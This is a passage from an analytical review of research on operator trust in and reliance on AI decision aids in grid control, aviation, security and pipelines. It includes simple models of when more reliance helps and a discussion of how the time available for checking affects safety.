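All eight operators finished every task, four of them without help. Their trust was only moderate, they had little experience with AI, and they disagreed about how much transparency they needed. So people can learn to use such a tool competently without trusting it very much, which is evidence against the idea that operators won't use a system until they trust it.

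The study provides less evidence about safety. Task success meant finding one's way through the tool, not choosing a good strategy for the grid. A workload of zero suggests the tasks were much easier than a busy shift. The researchers also picked two of the three operators for the second round because those two had done so well in the first. Several of the researchers work for TenneT. Most importantly, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, the AI never offered a worse solution during the test, so the operators had no chance to reject one.

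*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on observation in TenneT's control room, describes how operators combine information from many separate tools. When the forecast turns out to be wrong, a plan made the day before may no longer fit, and operators have to react to overloads with less time to find the best remedy. Koster also points out that GridOptions gives operators context and recommendations, but they can't discuss them with it. The thesis proposes new designs in which operator and software would work on a plan together.

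The GridOptions evaluation was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, AI4REALNET has drawn up a test plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan covers workload and trust, and includes simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. Tests with such failures could show whether operators notice when the advice no longer fits the state of the grid.

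*Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper, draws three lessons from a Norwegian project to develop AI for a wastewater treatment plant with many sensors. Explanations should be targeted, they should lead to some action by the user, and developers need to consider what happens when an explanation is inaccurate. These lessons come from development work rather than an experiment, but the second is consistent with the view of the experts in Toulouse, who saw little use for information that they had no time to act on.

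### Pilots choosing where to land

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied a decision for which the software lacked an important fact. Thirty-two airline pilots each flew three simulated flights and had to choose another airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack or the closure of their destination.

The pilots used one of four versions of a planning tool, eight pilots to each:

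- recommendations of up to three airports, with yellow and red marks showing which criteria an airport barely met or failed
- continuous support, which marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended none
- continuous support, with recommendations added in an emergency
- a plain table of airports with no AI

The researchers based the closure scenario on a real power cut that shut Hamburg airport. The tool did not account for traffic, and it recommended nearby Hanover. Hanover seemed an obvious choice, but in the real event it had filled up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool considered only what appeared in its table.

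All eight pilots who had only recommendations looked beyond the tool's ranking in this scenario, compared with two of the eight after the engine failure. Among pilots with no AI, the number who looked beyond the order of the table also rose, from four to seven. Most of the change therefore probably came from the situation, and it doesn't show that the pilots with recommendations had noticed the tool's blind spot.

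Pilots used the tool's explanations in ways its designers might not want. Some had already settled on an airport and took the absence of coloured marks as confirmation. For Hanover, the absence of marks would have given them no information about traffic. Others changed the tool's criteria until it recommended the airport they preferred, and then became more confident because its recommendation matched their choice.

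Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots decided faster when this support included recommendations. The study compares forms of support and doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. It is also better evidence of how pilots reason than of how often they make mistakes, because most flight diversions have no single right answer.

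### Security analysts and four kinds of explanation

Network security is easier to study because each alert is either a real attack or a false alarm. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts with help from an AI, four with each kind of explanation. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

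| | Confidence display | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Confidence with optional reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time in seconds | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People made better decisions with counterfactuals than with a confidence display or written reasons alone. One counterfactual, for example, stated that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. With some, users could move sliders to see how the AI's decision would change. Counterfactuals also raised workload, since testing the advice gave people more to do, whereas the heat map in Toulouse may have lowered it.

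These differences are large, but each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. All the participants saw some form of explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the four was better than no explanation. It doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how often people accepted its errors.

Accuracy and trust rose together across the four designs, as we would expect if the four-step argument were right. But better information could have raised both, even if trust didn't improve anyone's decisions. Rajhans labels the trust score "trust calibration", although it comes from a questionnaire and doesn't measure whether people trusted the AI more when it was right. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

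### Wrong verdicts about attacks on drones

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* comes closest to testing whether explanations help people reject errors. Its 57 participants knew something about AI but were not drone operators. They judged 20 verdicts, 14 right and six wrong, from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers also varied the software's confidence levels so that high confidence did not indicate a right verdict.

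A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a way to try different inputs. The rest could get the same information by asking a language model questions.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Followed right advice after starting out wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
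| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised people's accuracy to roughly 70%, mainly by making them agree with the software more often. Someone who accepted every verdict from the software would also have been right 70% of the time.

If each decision was simply whether the verdict was right, one can estimate how many wrong verdicts people accepted. Let R be the right verdicts they accepted and W the wrong ones, both as shares of all 20. People agree with the software when they accept a verdict, and they are correct when they accept a right one or reject a wrong one:

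agreement = R + W

accuracy = R + (0.3 − W)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

W = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 2

For the dashboard, W is (0.86 − 0.74 + 0.3)/2, or 0.21. Across the 20 verdicts, this means dashboard users accepted an average of 4.2 of the six wrong ones, or 70%. People who saw only the verdict also accepted about 70% of the wrong ones, and those who used the conversation accepted about 80%. Acceptance of right verdicts rose from about 76% with the verdict alone to about 93% with either explanation.

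By this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts without making them accept more wrong ones. The figures for keeping a right answer are more worrying, because people who had correctly doubted a wrong verdict changed their minds much more often when they had an explanation. Those figures are less certain, since they cover at most six verdicts per person and often fewer. Explanations did not help people catch the software's errors on either measure.

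The paper's main warning is that conversation makes people rely on the software too much, but its evidence for a difference between conversation and dashboard is weaker than its p-values suggest. The reported p-values for the differences in reliance among the three groups are very small, but the test statistics seem several times too large for 57 people with these averages and spreads. With 19 people in each group, the gap between 29% and 11% could arise by chance about one time in seven.

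Trust ratings did not reflect the problem. They averaged 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversation, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer either.

### Experts and novices

The students in Toulouse were more willing than the experts to use the system (p = 0.002) and expected it to help more with their work (p < 0.001). These results are much stronger than any effect of the heat map. In interviews, students also liked the heat map more than experts did. The ratings show no significant difference in how the heat map affected the two groups, but with 21 participants, the study could easily have missed one.

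Age may account for part of the contrast, since the experts were 41 on average and the students 22. The experts also had more experience to compare the algorithm with, and pointed out that it didn't capture some of their own strategies, such as spreading delays fairly over several flights. The students, who lacked that experience, were especially likely to doubt their own solution when the AI's differed from it.

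Rajhans reports a similar pattern among security analysts. Novices tended to trust written reasons too much, while professionals preferred explanations they could examine and manipulate. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two groups, so the size of the difference is unknown.

These findings are fair evidence that experts are harder to persuade, but not that they are better at catching an AI's mistakes. Testing that would require giving experts and novices the same wrong recommendations and counting how many each group accepted. For now, results from students probably overstate how readily experienced operators will adopt a system, and are a poor guide to how safely those operators will use it.

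### Few operators and few errors

The table sorts the nine studies by what they recorded. The last column shows whether each study compared an explanation with less explanation or none.

| Study | Participants | Recorded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO simulations | 36 controllers | Decisions, workload, ratings | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32 pilots | Decisions, reasoning | No |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Decisions, workload, trust | No |
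| *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI* | 57 people familiar with AI | Decisions, trust | Yes |
| Cartocci and colleagues | 11 experts, 10 students | Workload, ratings | Yes |
| Viebahn and colleagues | 8 grid operators | Tool use, workload, ratings | No |
| Procter and colleagues | Controllers, number not given | Comments | No |
| Procter and Rouncefield | 12 controllers | Observation, discussions | No |
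| Koster | Operators in one control room | Observation | No |

The advice often came from software that is easier to explain than a neural network. Hawk followed rules, the system in Toulouse and GridOptions searched for good solutions, and the pilots' tool added up weighted scores. Developers could take an explanation directly from the rules or the search, so the explanation was less likely to misdescribe the system. Results from these tools may therefore overstate how well explanations of opaque models would work.

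None of the simulated tasks had real consequences. The pilots only had to say which airport they would choose, and a wrong answer about a drone harmed nobody. People might check advice more carefully if lives depended on it, or less carefully because of stress and other duties.

Small samples are partly unavoidable because few people do these jobs. Viebahn and colleagues tested every user of GridOptions, so they couldn't have recruited more. But they could learn more from the same eight people by including wrong recommendations. If each operator saw five, the study would record 40 decisions about whether to accept a wrong recommendation. If the operators accepted 12, or 30%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That estimate would be rough but far more informative than a trust score.

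These studies need to include enough errors without making the tool unrealistic. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, an operator has to judge about 100 recommendations to see five wrong ones. At five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours. Researchers can save time by making the AI fail more often, as in the drone study, where six of the 20 verdicts were wrong. But people who keep seeing errors may become more watchful than an operator whose assistant has been right for months, so such a test could underestimate how often operators would accept wrong advice in a real control room.

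## How trust affects safety

An operator's trust affects safety only by changing how much the operator relies on the system. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Misuse can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) attributes much of operators' neglect of automation to false alarms, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If a fault is present in one check in 1,000, then 100,000 checks produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are real, and operators who have learned this will be slow to respond to the next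 one.

Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers introduce automation without considering how it affects human performance. This leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) explain how trust leads to misuse and disuse of automation. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust, their trust shapes whether they intend to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Lee and See link misuse to excessive trust, as when a cruise ship's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They link disuse to distrust, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

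They argue that the aim is appropriate reliance, which requires trust that does more than match a system's average quality. Trust should also change about as much as the system's capability does, a property they call resolution. The speed-dating participants had poor resolution, since a large difference in the model's accuracy changed their behaviour only slightly. Trust should also be specific to a function, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, and to a particular time, so that it falls during a storm and recovers after repairs.

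### When more reliance helps

A simple model shows when greater reliance makes success more likely. It has four quantities:

- p is the probability that a recommendation is right
- a is the probability that the operator accepts a right recommendation
- o is the probability that the operator accepts a wrong one
- h is the probability that the operator finds a successful remedy after rejecting a recommendation

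There are three routes to success. The operator can accept right advice, reject right advice and still find a remedy, or reject wrong advice and find a remedy:

success = p·a + p(1 − a)h + (1 − p)(1 − o)h

Rearranging gives

success = h + p·a(1 − h) − (1 − p)·o·h

The first term is how often the operator would succeed without the system. The second is the gain from accepting right advice when the operator would otherwise have failed. The third is the loss from accepting wrong advice when the operator would otherwise have succeeded.

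Now suppose the operator comes to trust the system more but gets no better at telling right advice from wrong, so that a and o both rise by the same amount d. Success changes by

d·[p(1 − h) − (1 − p)h] = d·(p − h)

More reliance of this kind helps only if p is greater than h, that is, if the system is right more often than the operator would succeed without it. The same condition applies to switching on a system that acts alone, because a and o are then both 1 and success equals p.

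The table shows how often an operator with h = 80% succeeds at three levels of reliance.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Success if the system is right 95% of the time | Success if the system is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 94.3% | 70.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 96.9% | 86.1% |

Moving from the first row to the second raises success by about five percentage points with the better system and lowers it by about six with the worse one. Acceptance of wrong advice rises slightly more than acceptance of right advice, so the move is slightly less favourable than the formula's equal rise in both. With the worse system, even the cautious operator in the first row would do better by ignoring the system, which would give 80% success.

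The operator in the third row does best with either system, because they accept nearly all right advice and reject most wrong advice. With the better system, that operator fails in about 32 cases out of 1,000, compared with 58 for the operator who accepts almost everything. Explanations that help operators judge individual recommendations make them more like the operator in the third row, whereas explanations that only raise trust make them more like the operator in the second, as happened in several of the laboratory experiments.

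### What the model leaves out

In the model, every recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator can only accept or reject it. A real operator could simulate the switch first. The model also leaves out time pressure, which can lower h considerably when a line is about to disconnect.

Another simplification is that h is the same whether the system is right or wrong. In practice, a storm that defeats the assistant may also defeat the operator. Let h₁ be the operator's chance of success after rejecting right advice, and h₂ their chance after rejecting wrong advice. Raising a and o equally then changes success by

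d·[p(1 − h₁) − (1 − p)h₂] = d·(p − average h)

The condition hardly changes, because the average covers all cases, whether the system is right or wrong. But the benefit of catching errors depends on h₂, the operator's chance of deciding correctly after rejecting wrong advice. With a system that is right 95% of the time, cutting acceptance of wrong advice from 95% to 30% raises success by 2.6 percentage points if h₂ is 80%, but by less than 0.7 points if it is 20%.

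The values of p and h also vary with conditions. An assistant might be right 95% of the time over a year but only 70% of the time in storms. An explanation that raised trust in all conditions would then improve the average result over the year but make operations during storms more dangerous.

### When some errors do more harm

The model counts all failures equally, but a wrong switch might start a cascade, while a failed attempt to reduce a power plant's output might cost only the one line. Let C be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and D the harm from rejecting a recommendation and then failing. The expected harm is

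(1 − p)·o·C + [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − o)]·(1 − h)·D

Raising a and o by d changes this by

d·[(1 − p)C − (1 − h)D]

Harm therefore falls only if

C / D < (1 − h) / (1 − p)

If a system is right 95% of the time and an operator succeeds 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.20/0.05, or 4. Raising trust indiscriminately then makes the grid less safe if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as a failed alternative, even though the system is right more often. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit with the same operator is 20.

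Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as a failed alternative. The table gives the results per 1,000 recommendations for the system that is right 95% of the time, counting each failed alternative as one unit of harm.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Failures | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 106 | 331 |
| 95% | 95% | 58 | 485 |
| 95% | 30% | 32 | 167 |

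Accepting nearly everything the assistant recommends cuts the number of failures almost in half but raises the harm by almost half. A company that judged its assistant by the share of problems solved would wrongly conclude that the grid had become safer.

### How reliance changes attention

The calculations so far treat an operator's attention and skill as fixed, but relying on a system may reduce both. An operator who has seen no errors for months has less reason to check, so o may rise. An operator who has stopped checking also reports fewer errors, so if a change to the grid makes the assistant less accurate, its developers may take longer to find out.

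A more accurate system could produce worse results if operators become less alert. Suppose an operator succeeds 80% of the time after rejecting the system's advice. With a system that is right in 95% of cases, an alert operator who accepts 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice succeeds 96.9% of the time. If the company installs a system that is right in 97% of cases, and the operator relaxes and accepts 95% of all advice, right or wrong, success falls to 96.2%.

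*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) offers a theory of why people stop checking an AI's answers. A person can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort and find the right answer for certain. They make the effort only if the AI's chance of error is greater than the burden of checking, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision. Suppose that fraction is a tenth. If the AI has a 15% chance of error in every case, the person always checks and is always right. If it has an 8% chance of error, the person never checks and is wrong 8% of the time.

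Dell'Acqua tested the idea on the 181 recruiters mentioned earlier, who judged applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants' real scores came from an international test of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters knew how accurate their assistant was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted. The table gives estimates for the 162 who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences between the groups.

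| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score that includes confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Buijsman's claim, cited earlier, that recruiters made worse decisions with the more accurate assistant needs qualifying. The two groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the number of clicks did not differ significantly either. The evidence for a real difference comes from the score that gave extra credit for being confident when right, and it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

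The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 85% assistant spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% assistant spent ten seconds longer. The weaker assistant seems to have made people work harder, while the stronger one left their effort about the same.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) objects that the recruiters relied on the better assistant too little. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right in 85% of cases instead of 74%. The reliance model supports this objection, since the assistant was right more often than unaided recruiters. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two assistants in different words, such as "very well" and "well", so the stated accuracy may not have caused the differences between groups. He doubts that the difference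 in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but thinks the difference in effort is more likely to.

Dell'Acqua's theory may fit a control room better than it fits the experiment with recruiters. In the theory, effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters could study an application closely and still misjudge someone's mathematics. A dispatcher with a good simulator can usually find out whether a switch will work. An operator who stops checking because the assistant is nearly always right therefore gives up much more by not checking than the recruiters did.

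Buijsman describes more recent evidence of complacency from Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), who had people play a game involving financial risk. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it too much, even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. The results were often bad for the players and sometimes for third parties.

People who readily trust automation can still be attentive. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. If so, a company couldn't find its least watchful operators by asking them how much they trust the system.

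### How reliance changes skill

Operators who rarely solve a problem themselves may also get worse at solving it, which would lower h. Dell'Acqua cites Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery as evidence that delegating too much can erode skill. The recruiters worked for only an hour, which was too short to show such an effect.

Under the reliance model, a company might not notice its operators losing skill. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time, the operators accept 95% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, and their own success rate falls from 80% to 60%. Overall success falls only from 94.3% to 93.3%, because the operators rarely act on their own judgement. But when the assistant is out of service, they fail 40% of the time instead of 20%.

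A loss of skill also gives operators more reason to rely on the assistant, because accepting more of its recommendations helps when p is greater than h, and h falls as skill declines. Regular practice without the assistant could slow this decline and would let managers measure it.

### An alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to the control room of FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio.

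The software was conventional and made no recommendations. It alerted operators with sounds and on-screen signals when a line disconnected or a measurement passed its limit. It stalled shortly after 14:14, and the company had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm system had failed.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring company calls about it at 14:32, but the operator dismisses the report |
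| 14:41 | The computer running the alarms fails, and the stalled program moves to a backup | The system pages an engineer |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Technical staff begin repairs without telling the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators don't notice |
| 15:08 | Technical staff restart the main computer | They believe they have fixed it, but don't ask the operators whether the alarms work |
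| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | The operators don't notice |
| 15:41 | A third major line is lost in the same way | The neighbouring company's report finally leads the operators to check |
| 15:42 | An operator tells technical staff that the alarms aren't working | They discuss a full restart but decide against it |

The large-scale blackout began a few minutes after 16:00. For most of the time before that, the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The rest of the system was still collecting valid measurements, so they could have found the lost lines by checking their screens one by one, but they did not know they needed to. They even used their outdated information to discount outside warnings from a nuclear plant, neighbouring companies and regional coordinators.

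FirstEnergy's operators relied on the absence of alarms more than the alarm software's record justified. Staff told investigators that the software had failed before. A regular signal that the software was still working would have been more useful than explanations of individual alarms, because there were no alarms to explain.

Trust alone does not explain the blackout. The Task Force also blames the company's failure to trim trees, its poor understanding of its own grid and weak support from the regional coordinator, whose analysis software wasn't working properly that afternoon. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions of people and organisations. The investigation shows that the operators relied on their alarms, but nobody measured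 how much they trusted them, so trust is only one plausible reason for that reliance.

### Alarms that operators explained away

Seven years later, operators made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, and the control room in Edmonton received a series of alarms. According to Canada's National Energy Board, the staff repeatedly misinterpreted them and failed to follow approved procedures. They attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap in the oil inside a pipe that can produce readings like those of a leak.

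Enbridge's staff restarted a ruptured oil pipeline twice before a telephone call from outside alerted them to the rupture, more than 17 hours after it happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) estimates that 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped, 81% of which entered the pipeline during the two restarts. If the staff had left the pipeline off, the spill might have been about a fifth of the size. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

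Enbridge had made this mistake before. During a 1991 spill in Minnesota, staff in the same control centre blamed alarms on column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to investigators quoted in The Tyee (2012). The company then set a ten-minute limit before shutdown, but staff didn't follow it in 2010.

This was underreliance, though not necessarily general distrust, since the staff may have believed that the alarms had a real but harmless cause. A familiar and plausible but incorrect explanation gave them a reason to reject a correct warning. That explanation came from people, but an automatic message suggesting column separation could have had the same effect.

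The two disasters cannot show which kind of error is more common, because investigators study cases where reliance went wrong and don't write reports about those where operators were right to believe or ignore an alarm. The disasters do show that conventional software can lead to both errors, even without machine learning.

Whether it is safer to trust a system too much or too little may depend on what it recommends. A leak alarm usually calls for a shutdown, which is expensive but returns the pipeline to a safe state. If one alarm in ten is real, obeying all of them means nine needless shutdowns for every leak stopped. That is still the safer policy as long as missing a leak does more than nine times as much harm as a needless shutdown. But wrongly following a recommendation to switch a substation can itself start a cascade of failures.

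A policy of obeying every alarm works only if people keep the system on. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* reports that when a control system makes a building uncomfortable, trust remains damaged after engineers fix the fault, and operators often disable the system. Disabling a building's control system mostly wastes energy, because thermostats, interlocks and other safeguards remain. On a pipeline, switching off an irritating leak detector could remove the only early warning of a spill.

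## The argument that trust matters for safety only when time is short

An operator who has time to test a recommendation doesn't have to take it on trust. Perhaps, then, trust matters for safety only when time is short. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An operator who can check a recommendation in time doesn't need to trust it.
2. If the operator checks it, safety depends on how good the check is.
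3. An operator who can't check it in time has to follow it or refuse it.
4. Which of these they do depends on how far they trust the system, so safety depends on that trust.

So trust matters for safety only when time is short.

This argument is reconstructed from steps that appear separately in other writing, but apparently nobody has published the whole. ISC2's *The Real AI Risks Are the Assumptions We Stop Challenging* (2026), from an association of cybersecurity professionals, comes close to the first step when it describes what explainability is for: "Without that capability, people are asked to trust; with it, they can challenge." *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint on AI in critical infrastructure, gives an example of the third step, in which a reactor operator may not have time to double-check the sensor readings and work out whether a recommendation is right. Truong and colleagues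 treat trust as a substitute for an explanation that people can't complete in time, but they discuss the time it takes to explain an output, not to check it.

Wala appears to hold the opposite view, that people trust a model more when they can verify what it does. Both views can be right. An operator who checks a recommendation doesn't need to trust it, but a long series of successful checks gives the operator grounds to trust the next recommendation.

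### Time to check and time to act

Three quantities make the argument exact:

- T is the available time, from the recommendation until it is too late to act
- c is the checking time, which the operator needs to find out independently whether the recommendation is right
- x is the acting time, from the operator's decision until the action takes effect

Let T be the time available, c the time needed to check a recommendation, and x the time needed to act on it. If T ≥ c + x, the operator can check the recommendation and still act on it. If x ≤ T < c + x, the operator has time to act but not to check first, so whether they follow the recommendation depends on whether they trust it. If T < x, only automatic protection can act in time, and the operator's trust is irrelevant.

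Suppose the operator needs six minutes to simulate the switch on the overloaded line and read the results, and two more to make the switch. The operator then needs eight minutes to check and act. The table shows three versions of the emergency.

| What happens | Time until the line disconnects | What the operator can do | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line carries 440 megawatts | 15 minutes | Simulate the switch, then carry it out | The simulation |
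| A nearby line fails and the flow rises to 520 megawatts | 5 minutes | Switch without simulating, or refuse | The operator's trust |
| Two nearby lines fail and the flow rises to 700 megawatts | 30 seconds | Nothing in time | Automatic protection |

With 15 minutes, a trusting operator and a distrustful one can do the same thing. Both simulate the switch, carry it out if the southern route has room, and reject it if not. If they reject it, they still have nine minutes to find another remedy, such as having a power plant produce less, which might take four minutes.

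The condition T ≥ c + x doesn't guarantee time for that other remedy. An operator with nine minutes would have three left after the simulation, which is enough to carry out a good switch but not enough to use the power plant if the switch is bad. In that case, the check would keep the operator from making things worse but couldn't save the line. To be sure of a remedy either way, the operator needs time for the check and the slower of the two actions, a total of ten minutes here.

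With five minutes, the operator has one minute to choose between an untested switch and the power plant, because the power plant takes four. With only three minutes, they can either switch or lose the line, so refusing to switch is also risky. In the reliance model, h is then zero, and a system that is right 95% of the time is worth following unless a wrong switch does more than 20 times as much harm as losing the line.

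Even when time is short, the operator's trust is decisive only if the operator is free to accept or reject the assistant's advice. A company could require its operators always to accept the advice, or never to accept it, when they have less than five minutes. The judgement of whoever wrote that rule would then matter more than the operator's trust.

An operator who has only 30 seconds to respond can't do anything useful. For this reason, nuclear engineers have long had to decide which actions to leave to people and which to automate. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), since replaced by later editions, set criteria for when an operator may carry out a safety action and when automatic protection must do it.

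People in a hurry also make more mistakes. In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether to require more automation. To rank the issue's priority, it used rough assumptions rather than measurements: trained operators fail about once in 100 actions during the stressful period just after an accident begins and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because better training and emergency procedures had addressed the concern.

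An operator who can act in time may still do worse than a machine. *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002) describes an analysis by Inagaki that compared the expected value of human and automatic control when time is critical. One such case is an engine failure just before V1, the speed beyond which a pilot can no longer safely abandon a take-off. Automation may therefore need to take over before T falls below x.

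### Blurred boundaries

In practice, each of these times varies. In a 2007 report on how staff at nuclear plants respond to fires, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. The NRC also wants enough spare time to recover from an initial slip.

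Suppose operators take an average of eight minutes to check and carry out the switch, and their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes. An operator with eight minutes would run out of time in half of all cases. Ten minutes would be too short in 16% of cases, and twelve in 2%. The NRC has funded work on how to determine this kind of probability for nuclear operators.

A check can also be partly complete. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how people check work that an AI has drafted, using a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

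1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is two minutes for the recommended switch, six minutes of checking would find 95% of errors. The table shows what an operator could find in other cases, after setting aside two minutes to act.

| Available time | Time left for checking | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 99.8% |
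| 8 minutes | 6 minutes | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 78% |
| 3 minutes | 1 minute | 39% |
| 2 minutes | None | 0% |

By this formula, an operator with five minutes wouldn't have to rely on trust alone. They could catch about three quarters of the errors if they spent all five minutes checking, but that would leave no time for the power plant. How well the formula fits depends on the kind of check. Someone comparing readings on several screens may spot an error at any moment, but a simulation that shows nothing until it finishes is useless if stopped halfway.

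### Explanations take time to read

Reading an explanation takes up some of the time available for checking. If reading the list of influential measurements takes one minute and the operator still has to run the full simulation, they need nine minutes instead of eight. An operator who has only eight and a half minutes would no longer have time to check.

An explanation helps with checking only if it saves more time than it takes to read. Suppose a diagram of the expected flows takes a minute to read and, by showing the operator which lines to look at, cuts the remaining check from six minutes to three. The operator then needs four minutes in total, so someone with five could check the switch with the diagram but not without it.

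An operator who has no time to check may have no time to read an explanation either. The operator with five minutes has one minute to choose between the switch and the power plant, and reading the list would take that whole minute. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) warns that too much detail could delay operators' own decisions at a critical moment.

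Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2025), in *When time is of the essence*, use a surgical case to argue that doctors, too, often lack the time to consider an explanation properly in urgent care. Wabro (2024), in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, points out that errors in explanations are hard to notice at a glance, and therefore suggests that a well-designed opaque system may sometimes be preferable to a less well-designed one that explains itself. This ethical argument draws on interviews with software engineers in cardiology and doesn't include a count of patients harmed or helped.

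If an explanation is to help when there are only five minutes to decide, operators must learn most of it beforehand, in training. Suppose they have learned from the engineers' analysis that the assistant performs poorly when more than two lines are lost. In an emergency, they need only count the lines that are out, which takes seconds. Operators can also use quiet days to check recommendations and find out where the assistant tends to fail. If they stop making these checks, they will know less about when to trust it in an emergency.

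Some explanations may be short enough to read during an emergency. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and more transparency made their decisions more accurate. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) recommends giving immediate explanations for safety-critical events and longer ones after the trip.

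### Operators who have time but don't check

The three cases show that trust can matter when time is short, but not that it matters only then. The most obvious objection is that trust also affects whether operators check a recommendation when they have time to do so. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had almost an hour to look for the lost lines on their screens, but they relied on their alarms, which were silent.

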